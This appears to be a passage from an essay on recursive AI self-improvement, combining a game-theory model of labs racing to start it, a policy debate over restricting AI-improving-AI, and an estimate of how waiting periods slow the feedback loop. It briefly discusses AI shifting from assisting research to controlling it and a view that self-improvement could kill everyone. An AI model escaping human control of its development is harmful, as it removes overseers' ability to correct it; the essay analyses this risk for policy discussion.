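Suppose first that the damage adds up. Starting then changes a player's result by 1 − r, whatever the other does, so a player gains by starting whenever r is less than 1. If both start, each ends up with 1 − 2r, which is a loss if r is more than 1/2. When r is between 1/2 and 1, the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player gains by starting but both lose if both start.

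Now suppose that the technology is either disastrous or safe, no matter who uses it. A second process then adds no further risk. The table shows the outcomes under both assumptions.

| Expected damage (r) | If the damage adds up | If a second process adds no risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Both start and gain 1/2 each | Both start and gain 3/4 each |
| 3/4 | Both start and lose 1/2 each | Both start and gain 1/4 each |
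| 3/2 | Neither starts | Either neither starts, or both start and lose 1/2 each |

The last case is a Stag Hunt, a game in which both players do best if they both cooperate, but each will cooperate only if they trust the other to. Conitzer compares it to two neighbours who share a house that may be extremely flammable. Neither would light candles if the other didn't. But if one neighbour already does, the house may burn down anyway, so the other might as well enjoy candles too. They could end up in this situation because they used to light small, safe candles and kept the habit when only large ones were available.

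Conitzer expects the truth to lie between the two assumptions. When r is 3/2, both players can still end up starting if the second process adds less than two thirds as much risk as the first.

An agreement needs penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each player gains by cheating. In a Stag Hunt, neither player wants to start if the other waits, so reliable evidence that the other is waiting could be enough. Outside evaluators working inside the laboratories could provide some of that evidence.

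But the model assumes that both players agree about the danger. Suppose that a second process adds no risk, and that one company estimates r at 3/2 while its rival estimates it at 1/4. The rival will start whatever the cautious company does, and the cautious company then does better by joining in. So one optimistic company can set off a race even if the other thinks that starting is a mistake.

### Should people restrict the use of AI to improve AI?

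Ball, who distinguishes weak from strong recursion, argues in Hyperdimensional that the risks of weak recursion don't justify a ban on using AI to improve AI. The same progress that makes AI more dangerous in chemistry or biology could also produce better materials and medicines. Attackers could already have used any security hole that an AI system finds. Companies also rely on AI to monitor their agents, improve their security and help with safety research, so a ban could make AI less safe.

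Ball does support laws to keep people in practical control of AI companies. He also wants the largest companies to work with evaluators embedded in their development teams, report worrying incidents, maintain strong security and undergo audits. These measures would make it easier to notice if AI went from assisting with the research to controlling it.

Conitzer agrees that AI can help with alignment, but doubts that people should hand over all of it. If they did, building the automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work that people did, and they would have to get it right without knowing which of the three levels to prepare for. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic and thinks recursive self-improvement would probably kill everyone if it arrived as soon as current trends suggest, but he points out that laboratories could stop or others could stop them. Ball's position is more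 convincing if outsiders can see strong recursion coming, but Anthropic's difficulty in recognising its own acceleration gives some reason to doubt that they can.

A waiting period is a compromise between a ban and unrestricted use. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve future ones. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that he recommended 60 to 90 days and said Anthropic might lengthen its own wait. Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)* quotes OpenAI describing its use of early versions of GPT-5.3-Codex to improve the training of later versions. A waiting period would slow this kind of practice.

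We can use Burtsev's limit on the speed of the feedback loop to estimate how much a wait would slow it. In the earlier example, with six-month rounds, the extra progress took at least 10 months to double. Adding 14 days to each round raises that minimum to 11 months, and adding 90 days raises it to about 15. The shorter wait gives Anthropic time to run more tests on each model but hardly slows the loop, and neither wait would delay a rival that hasn't adopted it.
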